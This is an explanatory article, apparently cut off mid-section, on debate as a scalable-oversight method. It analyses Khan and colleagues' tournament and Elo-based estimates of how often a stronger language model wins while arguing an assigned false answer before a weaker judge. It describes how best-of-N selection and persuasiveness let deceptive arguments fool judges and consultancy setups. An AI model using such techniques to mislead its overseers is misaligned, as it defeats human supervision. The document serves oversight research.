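# Debates between stronger and weaker language models: who wins, and how often the false side prevails

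## How model debates work and what makes one debater stronger

Debate is a method from AI safety research for checking answers that the checker could not work out alone. Two language models argue in writing for opposite answers to a question, usually over several rounds. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and chooses an answer. The judge can be a person or another model. Researchers class debate as a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hope that each debater, trying to win, will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can follow their arguments, which is easier than working out the answer alone.

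Debate works only if the debater with the correct answer (the true side) can compete with the debater with the incorrect one (the false side). A much stronger false side might out-argue the true side. There has been less research than one might expect on how often this happens and whether the same judge errs more as the gap in strength between the debaters widens. This is partly because the founding proposal set the problem aside.

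### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides who won, and might be told to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each agent's only goal is to win. The agents are trained on the verdicts, so over many games they should learn whatever strategy persuades the judge.

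Their worked example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of these points, but can weigh each one once a debater raises it. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply rather than covering everything worth knowing about Alaska and Bali, on the assumption that a strong opponent would have used a better objection if one existed. An analogy from complexity theory supports the idea, though Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the analogy assumes the honest side can run exponentially long simulations.

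Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as empirical, possibly true in some settings and false in others. Their informal evidence came from a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Alice, truthfully arguing for the cat, says that a particular small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob explains the green as a blade of grass. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie to explain why there isn't. Each lie has to fit all the surrounding facts, and the opponent can choose which fact to challenge.

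They also ran a small formal experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. Two players saw the whole digit, declared different labels, and took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not falsify. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The false side therefore won on about one image in nine in the six-pixel game. This setup favoured the false side, because the experimenters played out all nine possible false labels and counted a win if any of them succeeded. When they also let the false side switch labels during play, accuracy in the six-pixel game fell to 74.4%.

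Both players in that experiment were evenly matched, since they ran the same search procedure with the same budget of simulated moves. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate relies on agents of roughly equal strength, because an agent that is too strong may be able to lie in ways that its opponent cannot refute. They thought equality would be easy to arrange by using the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) for both agents, which makes the debate a *self-play debate*. The only remaining inequality is the order of speaking, which mattered a little. The honest player in the six-pixel game won 90.4% of the time when the liar moved first and 87.4% when the honest player did. They suggested several remedies for this, including simultaneous statements and a handicap like the extra points that the second player gets in Go. The proposal has no comparable remedy for unequal ability,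 since self-play was supposed to rule it out.

The assumption stuck. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a theoretical paper of 2025, still describes much of the experimental work as using symmetric debaters that differ only in who speaks first. (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) recommends giving the two debaters different jobs, which is another matter from giving them different strengths.)

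In the original 2018 game, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to lie. Most experiments since then assign one true and one false answer, as the digit experiment already did. Researchers need this to count how often the false answer wins. The results therefore measure how well a model defends a false answer when instructed to, but reveal little about how often it would choose one on its own.

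### The gap between debaters and the gap to the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy* to test what the opponent contributes to a debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is false half of the time, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The debaters and consultants were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, and the questions were about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued in place of the people, there was no difference between the two.

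In their error analysis, the true side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong. This is relevant to unequal debaters because it shows that the judge's mistakes often came from weak arguments for the truth, not only from skilled deception.

The terms "strong" and "weak" in the literature tend to blur two kinds of inequality. The *judge gap* is the difference in strength or knowledge between the debaters and the judge, and the *debater gap* is the difference in strength between the two debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) mostly varied the strength of the judge. In its main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, which kept the debater gap at zero, while the judges ranged from that same model down to the small Gemma 7B, so the judge gap ranged from zero to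 large.

A judge much weaker than the debaters cannot check their claims alone, so it needs them to point out which ones to check. If one debater is much weaker than its opponent, it may fail to do this, which leaves even a fairly good judge with little basis for a decision.

Experimenters create a gap between the debaters and the judge in one of two ways. They can hide something from the judge, usually the text that the questions are about, which is called *information asymmetry*. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Or they can use a less capable model as the judge. Neither method closely reproduces the future situation that motivates the research, in which people would judge systems far more capable than themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that a weak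 model may reason about arguments too poorly to give a useful signal, and that hiding text captures only one part of the gap. Irving raised the difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* when he asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

Three papers from 2026 continue the work on the judge gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* deliberately weakens the judge and finds that an extra round of rebuttal then helps more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests both people and weaker models as judges, with mixed results for the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results are about who is judging, so they don't show what happens when one debater is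 stronger than the other.

### Where a debater's strength comes from

The obvious reason one debater is stronger than another is general capability. A more capable model reads more accurately and spots more of its opponent's mistakes. But general capability is different from skill at a particular game, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) rates the two separately, as "general Elo" and "domain Elo", to model how skill at the game rises with general capability.

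*Persuasiveness* is closer to what wins debates. It is how often judges choose a debater's answer, averaged over debates where the debater defends the true answer and debates where it defends a false one. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key, so Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommend improving it when developing debaters. A persuasive debater doesn't necessarily argue well, however. Their model judges rated longer arguments more highly, so they had to cap each argument at 150 words.

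A debater can also be stronger because it has facts that its opponent lacks. In debates with information asymmetry, both debaters usually read the hidden text, but a designer could give it to only one of them. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) does something similar in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. One agent argues from the documents while its challenger starts from its existing knowledge, because the designers worried that agents that all had the documents would accept them uncritically.

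Training can also make one debater stronger. A developer can reward a model for winning debates, and Quanta Magazine reports that Michael's group found non-expert judges did better with debaters trained this way. If only one of two identical models gets this training, the result is a debater gap.

Finally, a debater can have more attempts at each argument. In *best-of-N*, it writes N candidate arguments and uses the one that a rating model rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues put each candidate into the transcript opposite a dummy reply that merely asserts that the other answer is better. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, then has to name the right answer, and the candidate that gives the debater's answer the highest probability goes into the debate. This method makes the debater more persuasive without changing the model, by using an amount of computing time that the experimenter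 can set precisely. Khan and colleagues used values of N up to 32, and in some conditions they added a critic, a model that suggests improvements before the debater submits its argument.

A debater's strength on the false side also depends on its willingness to defend a false answer. Chat models are trained on human ratings, which encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a false answer, even when explicitly told not to. A concession makes the judge's task trivial, so a very capable model can look weak on the false side, and the judge's high accuracy doesn't show how well the model would do if it tried.

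### Putting strength on a scale

Researchers compare debaters with the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the share of debates that the first one should win is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of their debates. A debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent is expected to win 64%, one rated 200 points higher 76%, and one rated 400 points higher 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues set plain Claude 2.1's rating to zero.

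They obtained the ratings from *cross-play debates* between two different models or between differently equipped versions of one model. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they had each pair debate every question twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaged the two win rates. They then chose the ratings that best predicted these averages.

The rating system's central limitation, according to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), is that it assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This may not hold for debaters with different styles. Ratings also depend on the judge. In the tournament of Khan and colleagues, two debaters rated 139 points apart with model judges did about equally well with human judges.

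A single rating mixes a debater's record when arguing true answers with its record when arguing false ones. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater a true-side rating for when it argues the correct answer and a false-side rating for when it argues the incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues also split their debaters this way. A debater's *truth advantage* is its true-side rating minus its false-side rating. The Elo formula applies as before, except that each debate now matches a true-side rating against a false-side rating. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) instead splits each model by whether its assigned answer agrees with its prior belief.

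In an example with invented numbers, a strong debater has a rating of 100 when arguing the false side, and a weak debater has a rating of 60 when arguing the true side. With a 40-point lead, the strong debater wins 56% of these debates, so the judge is wrong more often than right. If the weak debater's true-side rating were 140 instead, the strong debater would trail by 40 points and win only 44%. The strong debater might still be better overall, but arguing the true side would give the weak one enough of an advantage to win more often.

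A debater's overall level is the average of its two ratings. Algebra shows that the strong debater will win most of its false-side debates if its lead in overall level is larger than the average of the two debaters' truth advantages, and lose most of them if the lead is smaller.

### What win rates and self-play accuracy conceal

The stronger debater's win rate when it argues for the false answer is more informative than its overall win rate, because if "stronger" means "has the higher average win rate", the stronger debater wins on average by definition. To illustrate this with the invented example, we can add a true-side rating of 250 for the strong debater, whose false-side rating is 100, and a false-side rating of 0 for the weak debater.

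| Invented ratings | Weak debater's true-side rating is 60 | Weak debater's true-side rating is 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong debater's wins with the true answer | 81% | 81% |
| Strong debater's wins with the false answer | 56% | 44% |
| Strong debater's wins overall | 68% | 63% |
| Judge accuracy over all these debates | 63% | 68% |

The strong debater wins well over half of its debates in both columns, but it usually wins with a falsehood in only one of them. Measuring strength another way, such as by general capability or the number of attempts per argument, avoids the circularity because the stronger debater could then lose. Even so, the overall win rate would not separate wins with true answers from wins with false ones.

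Judge accuracy can also mislead because it is measured in debates between two copies of the same debater. Khan and colleagues define it as the share of correct verdicts in such debates. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which evolves debate strategies by selecting for persuasiveness, uses the same definition. The debater's overall level cancels out, so accuracy depends only on its truth advantage. The invented strong debater has a truth advantage of 150 points, so a judge would be right in 70% of its debates against itself. If it instead argued the false side against the weak debater, whose true-side rating is 60, the judge would be right in 44%.

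The two figures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the strong debater had started with ratings of 100 on the true side and 50 on the false side, then improved to 250 and 100. Its self-play accuracy would rise from 57% to 70%, but its win rate with false answers against the unchanged weak debater would also rise, from 49% to 56%. A finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate in self-play therefore doesn't show whether a stronger debater wins more often with false answers against a weaker one. Only cross-play results, separated by which debater argued for the true answer, can settle that.

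## A tournament of twenty debaters on reading comprehension

In December 2023, Khan and colleagues ran a cross-play tournament among twenty debaters of different strengths. The models are now several generations old, but the tournament is still useful because each pair of opponents argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time. The published win rates average the two assignments, so they only set limits on how often the stronger debater won with the false answer. In four of the forty pairings, those limits imply that the stronger debater must have won most of the debates in which it defended the false answer.

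### Hidden stories and checked quotations

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used only those about science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so judges were unlikely to know them. The researchers kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of those who had 45 seconds with the text did. Of the four possible answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

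Both debaters read the story, but the judge doesn't. When a debater quotes a passage, a program compares it with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge sees exact matches marked as verified and all other quotations marked as unverified, and is told to trust only the verified ones. The check shows only that the words are in the story, so it's up to the opponent to dispute whether they were quoted fairly.

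Each debate has three rounds. The debaters write simultaneously in every round, so neither gets the last word. They are prompted to present their own case first, then criticise the opponent's, then answer the opponent's criticisms. Each argument can be up to 150 words, for a maximum of 900 per transcript. Each debater can plan in a private scratchpad. Both get the same prompt whichever answer they defend, so the wording gives the judge no clue about which answer is correct.

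When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other using best-of-16 sampling and another copy judged, the judge chose correctly 75.6% of the time. Without a debate, model judges chose correctly 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% when it could read the whole story.

### How much extra attempts are worth

Khan and colleagues built twenty debaters: seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and one of Claude 1.3. The versions of a model differed in how many candidate arguments they wrote, how many critiques they received before revising, or both.

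Some pairings matched two versions of the same model, which shows how much extra attempts add. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude 2.1 with four candidates beat Claude 2.1 with one in 60% of debates, and sixteen candidates beat four in 56%. GPT-4-Turbo gained less. Sixteen candidates beat four in 53% of debates, and thirty-two were no better than sixteen. The version with thirty-two also used a setting that makes the output more varied, and Khan and colleagues suspect they made it too varied. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained by far the most, with sixteen candidates beating one in 77% of debates.

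A weaker model probably gains more because its arguments vary more in quality, which leaves more bad ones to discard. Khan and colleagues similarly found that the rating model's scores for sixteen candidates were more spread out on the false side than on the true side.

Critiques helped less than extra candidates did. Claude 2.1 with eight candidates beat Claude 2.1 with sixteen critiques in 60% of debates. Khan and colleagues inferred that recognising a good argument is easier than writing a criticism that improves one. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on arguments by human debaters, which raised its rating only part of the way to Claude 2.0's, and added transcripts of past debates to Claude 2.1's prompt, which had very little effect. The underlying model mattered more than any of these additions.

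Michael, whose own group had found no benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4, told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had made the models good enough at debating to start producing results. The team improved the debaters by selecting among candidates and did not change the models' weights, although the magazine describes them as trained to be persuasive. Elasky and Nakasako later found that choosing the best of four speeches helped debate in particular on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

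### When the stronger debater had the false answer

The tournament used 40 of the 190 possible pairings of its twenty debaters. It followed a Swiss system, in which each round matches debaters with similar records. This saves money and ranks the debaters well, but it produces few of the lopsided contests that would be most informative here. In 29 of the 40 pairings, the winner took less than 60% of the debates with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In nine of those 29, the winner's share was within about four percentage points of 50%, a margin that chance could explain with 582 debates per pairing (291 questions, each argued twice).

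Simple algebra gives the limits on the stronger debater's win rate with false answers. Let *t* be its win rate with true answers, *f* its win rate with false answers, and *w* the average of the two. Then

$$f = 2w - t$$

Since *t* can't exceed 1, *f* must be at least 2*w* − 1. If we also assume that the debater does at least as well with true answers as with false ones, *f* is at most *w*. Khan and colleagues' ratings support this assumption, because their debaters were generally more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer.

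The table gives these limits for the eleven pairings in which the winner took at least 60% of the debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo, along with the overall win rates when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. The rating gaps come from applying the Elo formula to each pairing's win rate with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, so they differ somewhat from the gaps between ratings fitted to the whole tournament.

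| Stronger debater against weaker debater | Rating gap | Overall wins, GPT-4-Turbo judging | Overall wins, Claude 2.1 judging | Overall wins, GPT-3.5-Turbo judging | Possible wins with the false answer, GPT-4-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (16 critiques) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (1 candidate) | 323 | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% | 73–87% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (4 candidates, 8 critiques) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (2 candidates) | 274 | 82.9% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 66–83% |
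| GPT-4-Turbo (32 candidates) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (8 candidates) | 262 | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% | 64–82% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16 candidates) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (1 candidate) | 214 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% | 55–77% |
| Claude 2.1 (4 candidates, 8 critiques) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (16 candidates) | 168 | 72.5% | 64.3% | 59.7% | 45–73% |
| Claude 1.3 (1 candidate) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (4 candidates) | 111 | 65.5% | 57.8% | 54.4% | 31–66% |
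| Claude 2.1 (16 candidates) against Claude 2.1 (2 critiques) | 93 | 63.1% | 59.7% | 56.3% | 26–63% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (4 candidates) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (1 candidate) | 86 | 62.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% | 24–62% |
| Claude 1.3 (1 candidate) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (8 candidates) | 86 | 62.1% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 24–62% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (8 candidates) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (2 candidates) | 83 | 61.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% | 23–62% |
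| Claude 2.1 (8 candidates) against Claude 2.1 (16 critiques) | 72 | 60.2% | 59.6% | 53.0% | 20–60% |

In the first four rows, the stronger debater won more than half of its debates for the false answer, whatever its record with true answers. In the first row, it won at least 73% of them. The loser in all four was a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The fourth row is the most striking because the same model argued both sides, with the same knowledge and access to the same story. Writing sixteen candidates to the opponent's one was enough for the stronger version to win at least 55% of its debates for the false answer.

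From the fifth row down, and in the 29 closer pairings, the range spans 50%, so it doesn't show whether the stronger debater won most of its debates for the false answer. The Elo formula can narrow the range if we assume a value for the truth advantage. If the two debaters' truth advantages average 100 points, equivalent to a judge accuracy of 64% in self-play, the winner in the fifth row would have won just over 60% of its debates for the false answer, the winner in the sixth row 53%, and a debater that won only 53.5% of its debates overall about 40%. With an average of 200 points, equivalent to an accuracy of 76%, these figures would be 53%, 43% and 28%. So a slightly stronger debater probably lost most of its debates for the false answer, and the stronger debater seems to have started winning most of them at a rating gap of around 100 to 200 points.

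The same algebra limits how often the judge can have been right. The judge is right when the stronger debater wins with the true answer or loses with the false one, so its accuracy is (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2, which equals *t* + 0.5 − *w* and can't exceed 1.5 − *w*. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was therefore right in at most 63.5% of the debates in the first row, and at most 67%, 68% and 73% in the next three. All four limits are below the 75.6% accuracy that the same judge achieved when two copies of the best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debated each other, although that figure comes from different questions.

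The ceilings on the judge's accuracy fall as the rating gap between debaters widens. Khan and colleagues report accuracy only for self-play, so we don't know how far below these ceilings the judge was. Their rating model predicts that accuracy also falls. If each debater's rating is 200 points higher when it argues for the true answer, a judge would be right in 76% of debates between equals, 70% with a gap of 200 points and 60% with a gap of 400. These figures follow from the formula, and nobody tested them in the tournament.

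### The same transcripts before three judges

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the tournament while it was running, then gave the finished transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge. In the five most lopsided pairings, the stronger debater won on average 80% of debates with GPT-4-Turbo judging, 73% with Claude 2.1 and 67% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The weaker judges responded less to differences between debaters. With Claude 2.1 as the judge, only the first two pairings in the table are lopsided enough to prove that the stronger debater won most of its debates for the false answer, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo none are.

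A judge that chooses more at random will side with the stronger debater less often, whether that debater is right or wrong, so siding with strong liars less often doesn't make a weak judge better at resisting them. In self-play, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges for every debater, so its greater responsiveness to argument helped the truth more than it hurt it. In mismatched debates, the same responsiveness also lets a much stronger debater win with a falsehood.

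Longer debates didn't help the weaker judge either. Khan and colleagues extended debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo to up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about level, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell markedly after the second round. They concluded that the false side becomes more persuasive to model judges as a debate goes on. But in their own data, GPT-4-Turbo gave the false side's candidate arguments lower scores from round to round, which suggests the conclusion doesn't hold for that model. Perhaps the weaker judge had trouble following the longer transcripts.

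### Why accuracy rose in self-play

In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger truth advantage. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. With all three judges, judge accuracy in these debates rose with the debater's overall rating, which is the finding that gave the paper its title.

As the invented ratings illustrated, neither result shows that a weak debater arguing for the truth beats a strong one arguing for a falsehood, because in self-play any improvement strengthens both sides.

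The paper gives three of the overall ratings as numbers, which is enough to estimate roughly how often GPT-4-Turbo should win when it argues for the false answer. GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen candidates has a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with four candidates 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen candidates −60. GPT-4-Turbo's self-play accuracy of 75.6% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 196 points. It leads Claude 2.1 by only 62 points, so it should win no more than about 45% of its debates for the false answer against Claude 2.1, unless Claude 2.1 argued worse with true answers than with false ones. It leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by 201 points and should win between 51% and 64% of its debates for the false answer against that model, if GPT-3.5-Turbo's truth advantage is between zero and GPT-4-Turbo's. These are estimates, since the ratings pool three judges and the accuracy comes from one, but they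 agree with the pattern in the tournament, where arguing for the true answer can make up for a modest deficit in persuasiveness but not a large one.

### Consultants without an opponent

In consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, greater persuasiveness lowered judge accuracy instead of raising it. As Khan and colleagues increased the number of candidate arguments, consultants with the false answer gained more than consultants with the true one. With GPT-4-Turbo and sixteen candidates, accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, because their training rewards honesty. Selecting among many candidates would then help the false side more, since it can pick out deceptive arguments that the model rarely produces on its first attempt.

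In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and only one candidate per argument. The judge was right 97.5% of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the true answer and 32.5% after hearing one argue for the false answer. These average 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%. In debate, the judge was right 82.5% of the time. In this small sample, adding an equally strong opponent to a consultant arguing for the false answer therefore raised the judge's accuracy from 32.5% to 82.5%.

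The weaker the true side is, the more a debate should resemble consultancy for the false answer, because the judge hears a good case for that answer and little against it. If so, accuracy in very unequal debates would fall between those two figures. With only 40 questions, each figure has a standard error of about six or seven points, which is too large to tell whether Fleming's debates without extra candidates were more accurate than the original ones with sixteen.

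### Human judges

Khan and colleagues also recruited people to judge debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, each choosing its arguments from sixteen candidates. They trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed with one another most often and explained their verdicts best, so the selection didn't depend on knowing the right answers. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference.

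In January 2024 the experimenters collected another 519 human judgements on two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with four candidates and GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen. Judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, so the relation between persuasiveness and accuracy seems to hold for people too, but only loosely, since the 139-point rating gap between these two debaters made little difference to human judges. The questions also differed from those in the main test. Each debater again faced a copy of itself, so this run includes no human judgements of debates between unequal models.

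The error analysis is more useful for that purpose. For every wrong verdict in the main test, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded what had gone wrong. A verdict could have several causes. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the true side had used its evidence poorly. Often the story contained a line that proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent, and the true side either didn't quote it or repeated a quotation from an earlier round. In 26%, the true side hadn't responded adequately to the opponent's arguments. Judges had misread or overlooked something in 25% and made an invalid inference in only 2%.

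So most of these errors began when the true side, though as capable as its opponent, failed to give the judge what the judge needed. A weaker debater would presumably fail more often. In the model-judged tournament, weaker debaters used fewer verified quotations, repeated themselves more and sometimes invented quotations. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the correct answer was inherently hard to demonstrate with quotations, so even a stronger true side might have lost.

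When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judges' verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read the transcript of a different debate on the question, so the gain could come from averaging out the judges' mistakes or from giving the true side several chances to find the right quotation. Khan and colleagues leave open which it was. If the gain came mainly from averaging out mistakes, pooling would do little for a true side that is weak in every debate.

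### Quotations, length and the judge's taste

Judges' accuracy in these debates depends heavily on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only its own arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Free argument therefore helped the false side, which could lie more easily when there was no checked evidence. A debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who hasn't read the real one could not tell. The comparison used equally strong debaters. With unequal ones, losing verified quotations would probably hurt a weak debater on the true side more, since a debater can win a point with a passage that everyone accepts as genuine without much skill in presenting it.

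The check helps only if the judge uses it. The first judge prompts included too little about verification, and GPT-4-Turbo gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. The experimenters found this by relabelling one side's quotations as unverified in transcripts of 150 questions and seeing whether the verdicts changed. The verdicts changed only after the experimenters rewrote the prompt.

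Some of a debater's rating may also reflect factors other than the quality of its arguments. In a separate tournament, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and their ratings rose with length. In the main tournament, the program rejected arguments that were over the word limit or shorter than 70 words. If it ran out of acceptable candidates, it cut a longer one to fit the limit. Model judges also favoured answers based on their position on the page, so every judge read each transcript twice, with the order swapped the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident. Averaging the two readings cancels the position bias but leaves some verdicts close to arbitrary.

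The debaters may also have learned to please one judge. GPT-4-Turbo both selected the candidate arguments in the tournament and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without chat training, selected the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Using the same model for both roles therefore contributed to the headline result, but it can't explain all of it, because accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

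The pairings show traces of the same effect. GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen candidates beat Claude 2.1 with sixteen in 53.5% of debates when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 54.9% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was, and 56.9% when Claude 2.1 was. GPT-4-Turbo did worst when judged by its own model, probably because GPT-4-Turbo had already selected Claude 2.1's arguments, and that selection helps less before a judge with other preferences.

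This matters for unequal debates because a debater that can rehearse against the judge has an advantage over an opponent that can't. GPT-3.5-Turbo had this advantage over its single-candidate version in the fourth row of the table, and its win rate fell from 77.4% to 72.8% and 64.3% with the other two judges. But Claude 2.1's win rate in the first row, where its advantage came from critiques and a better model, fell by a similar proportion. The weaker judges' general lack of discernment can therefore explain most of the decline.

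### Debaters that concede

Khan and colleagues spent much of their preparation trying to stop debaters from conceding when they had the false answer. They chose the most tempting wrong answer partly because a long story usually contains passages that seem to support it. They had each debater restate its assigned answer before seeing the story, which helped Claude 2.1 in particular. Critiques led to more concessions, since a critic might demand evidence that didn't exist and the debater would then admit there was none. Small changes in wording had large effects. After one revision of the consultants' prompt, concessions appeared in an additional 3% of questions.

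Khan and colleagues also tried giving the false side its own prompt, with advice on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up because the debaters had started to admit that they were defending the wrong answer. Since such concessions raise accuracy but lower a debater's overall rating, Khan and colleagues recommend using the rating rather than accuracy to judge a change to the prompts.

Concession probably doesn't explain why the truth advantage grew with persuasiveness. The rating model will score an argument that concedes badly, so choosing from more candidates should remove concessions and help the false side most, yet the truth advantage still increased. Concession could still have raised the truth advantage of all the debaters, or of some models more than others. The tournament results would then understate how well a strong debater that is fully willing to deceive could do. Khan and colleagues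 acknowledge that debate might work less well with deceptive models.

Later models also resisted arguing for false claims. BlueDot's *An interactive platform for exploring debate as a scalable oversight tool*, which came out of a course on AI safety, began as a test of how large a gap between debaters and judge a debate can tolerate. One idea was to see whether OpenAI's o1 could convince GPT-3.5 that London is the capital of France. The models refused to argue against objective facts, so the project became a website for debates on topics of the user's choice. Mester, in *Arguing for the Truth?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet debate Gemini 1.5 Pro on general knowledge questions, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Each model was assigned both true and false answers to defend, as in the tournament, but the debaters sometimes challenged their assigned positions. When that happens, a win for the true side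 may reflect the loser's reluctance more than its ability.

### Trials without a hidden text

Before they settled on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge and the debaters saw the same material. GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge on ten sets of test questions, including MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects. On every set except TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the judge did worse after a debate than GPT-4 did when it simply answered the questions itself. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better on MMLU after reading debates between copies of GPT-4 than it did alone. The experimenters suspected that Claude 2 couldn't reason well enough about the arguments.

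One explanation from Khan and colleagues is that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, whereas a judge who hasn't read the story depends on the debaters. Another is that, on questions with a definite proof or calculation, the debater on the false side struggled to write anything convincing and often conceded or pointed out the error in its own solution.

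They then turned to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that GPT-4 answered correctly less than 40% of the time. They hoped that debate would help more where the judge knew less. But judging by the transcripts they read, the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case either, so the judge learned little from them. On such questions, a debater who has the right answer but can't explain why it's right gains little from having it, and the more persuasive debater would probably win with either answer.

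## The same question on mathematics, science and logic problems

In the QuALITY tournament, the judge couldn't see the story and depended on the debaters for its facts. On a mathematics or logic problem, the judge sees everything that the debaters see. It may be able to check a false argument, which should help a weak debater on the true side. But if the problem is too hard for the judge, it has no verified quotations to help it. Results on such problems vary in how often the true side wins. In one experiment, a strong debater with the false answer beat a much weaker opponent in almost four debates out of five.

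### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the results on stories held for other subjects. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced every question to a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer.

Three of the tasks are *extractive*, meaning the debaters can quote from a text hidden from the judge. These are QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the debaters see an expert's explanation of the correct answer. In that version, the false side has to find support for its answer in an explanation of the correct one.

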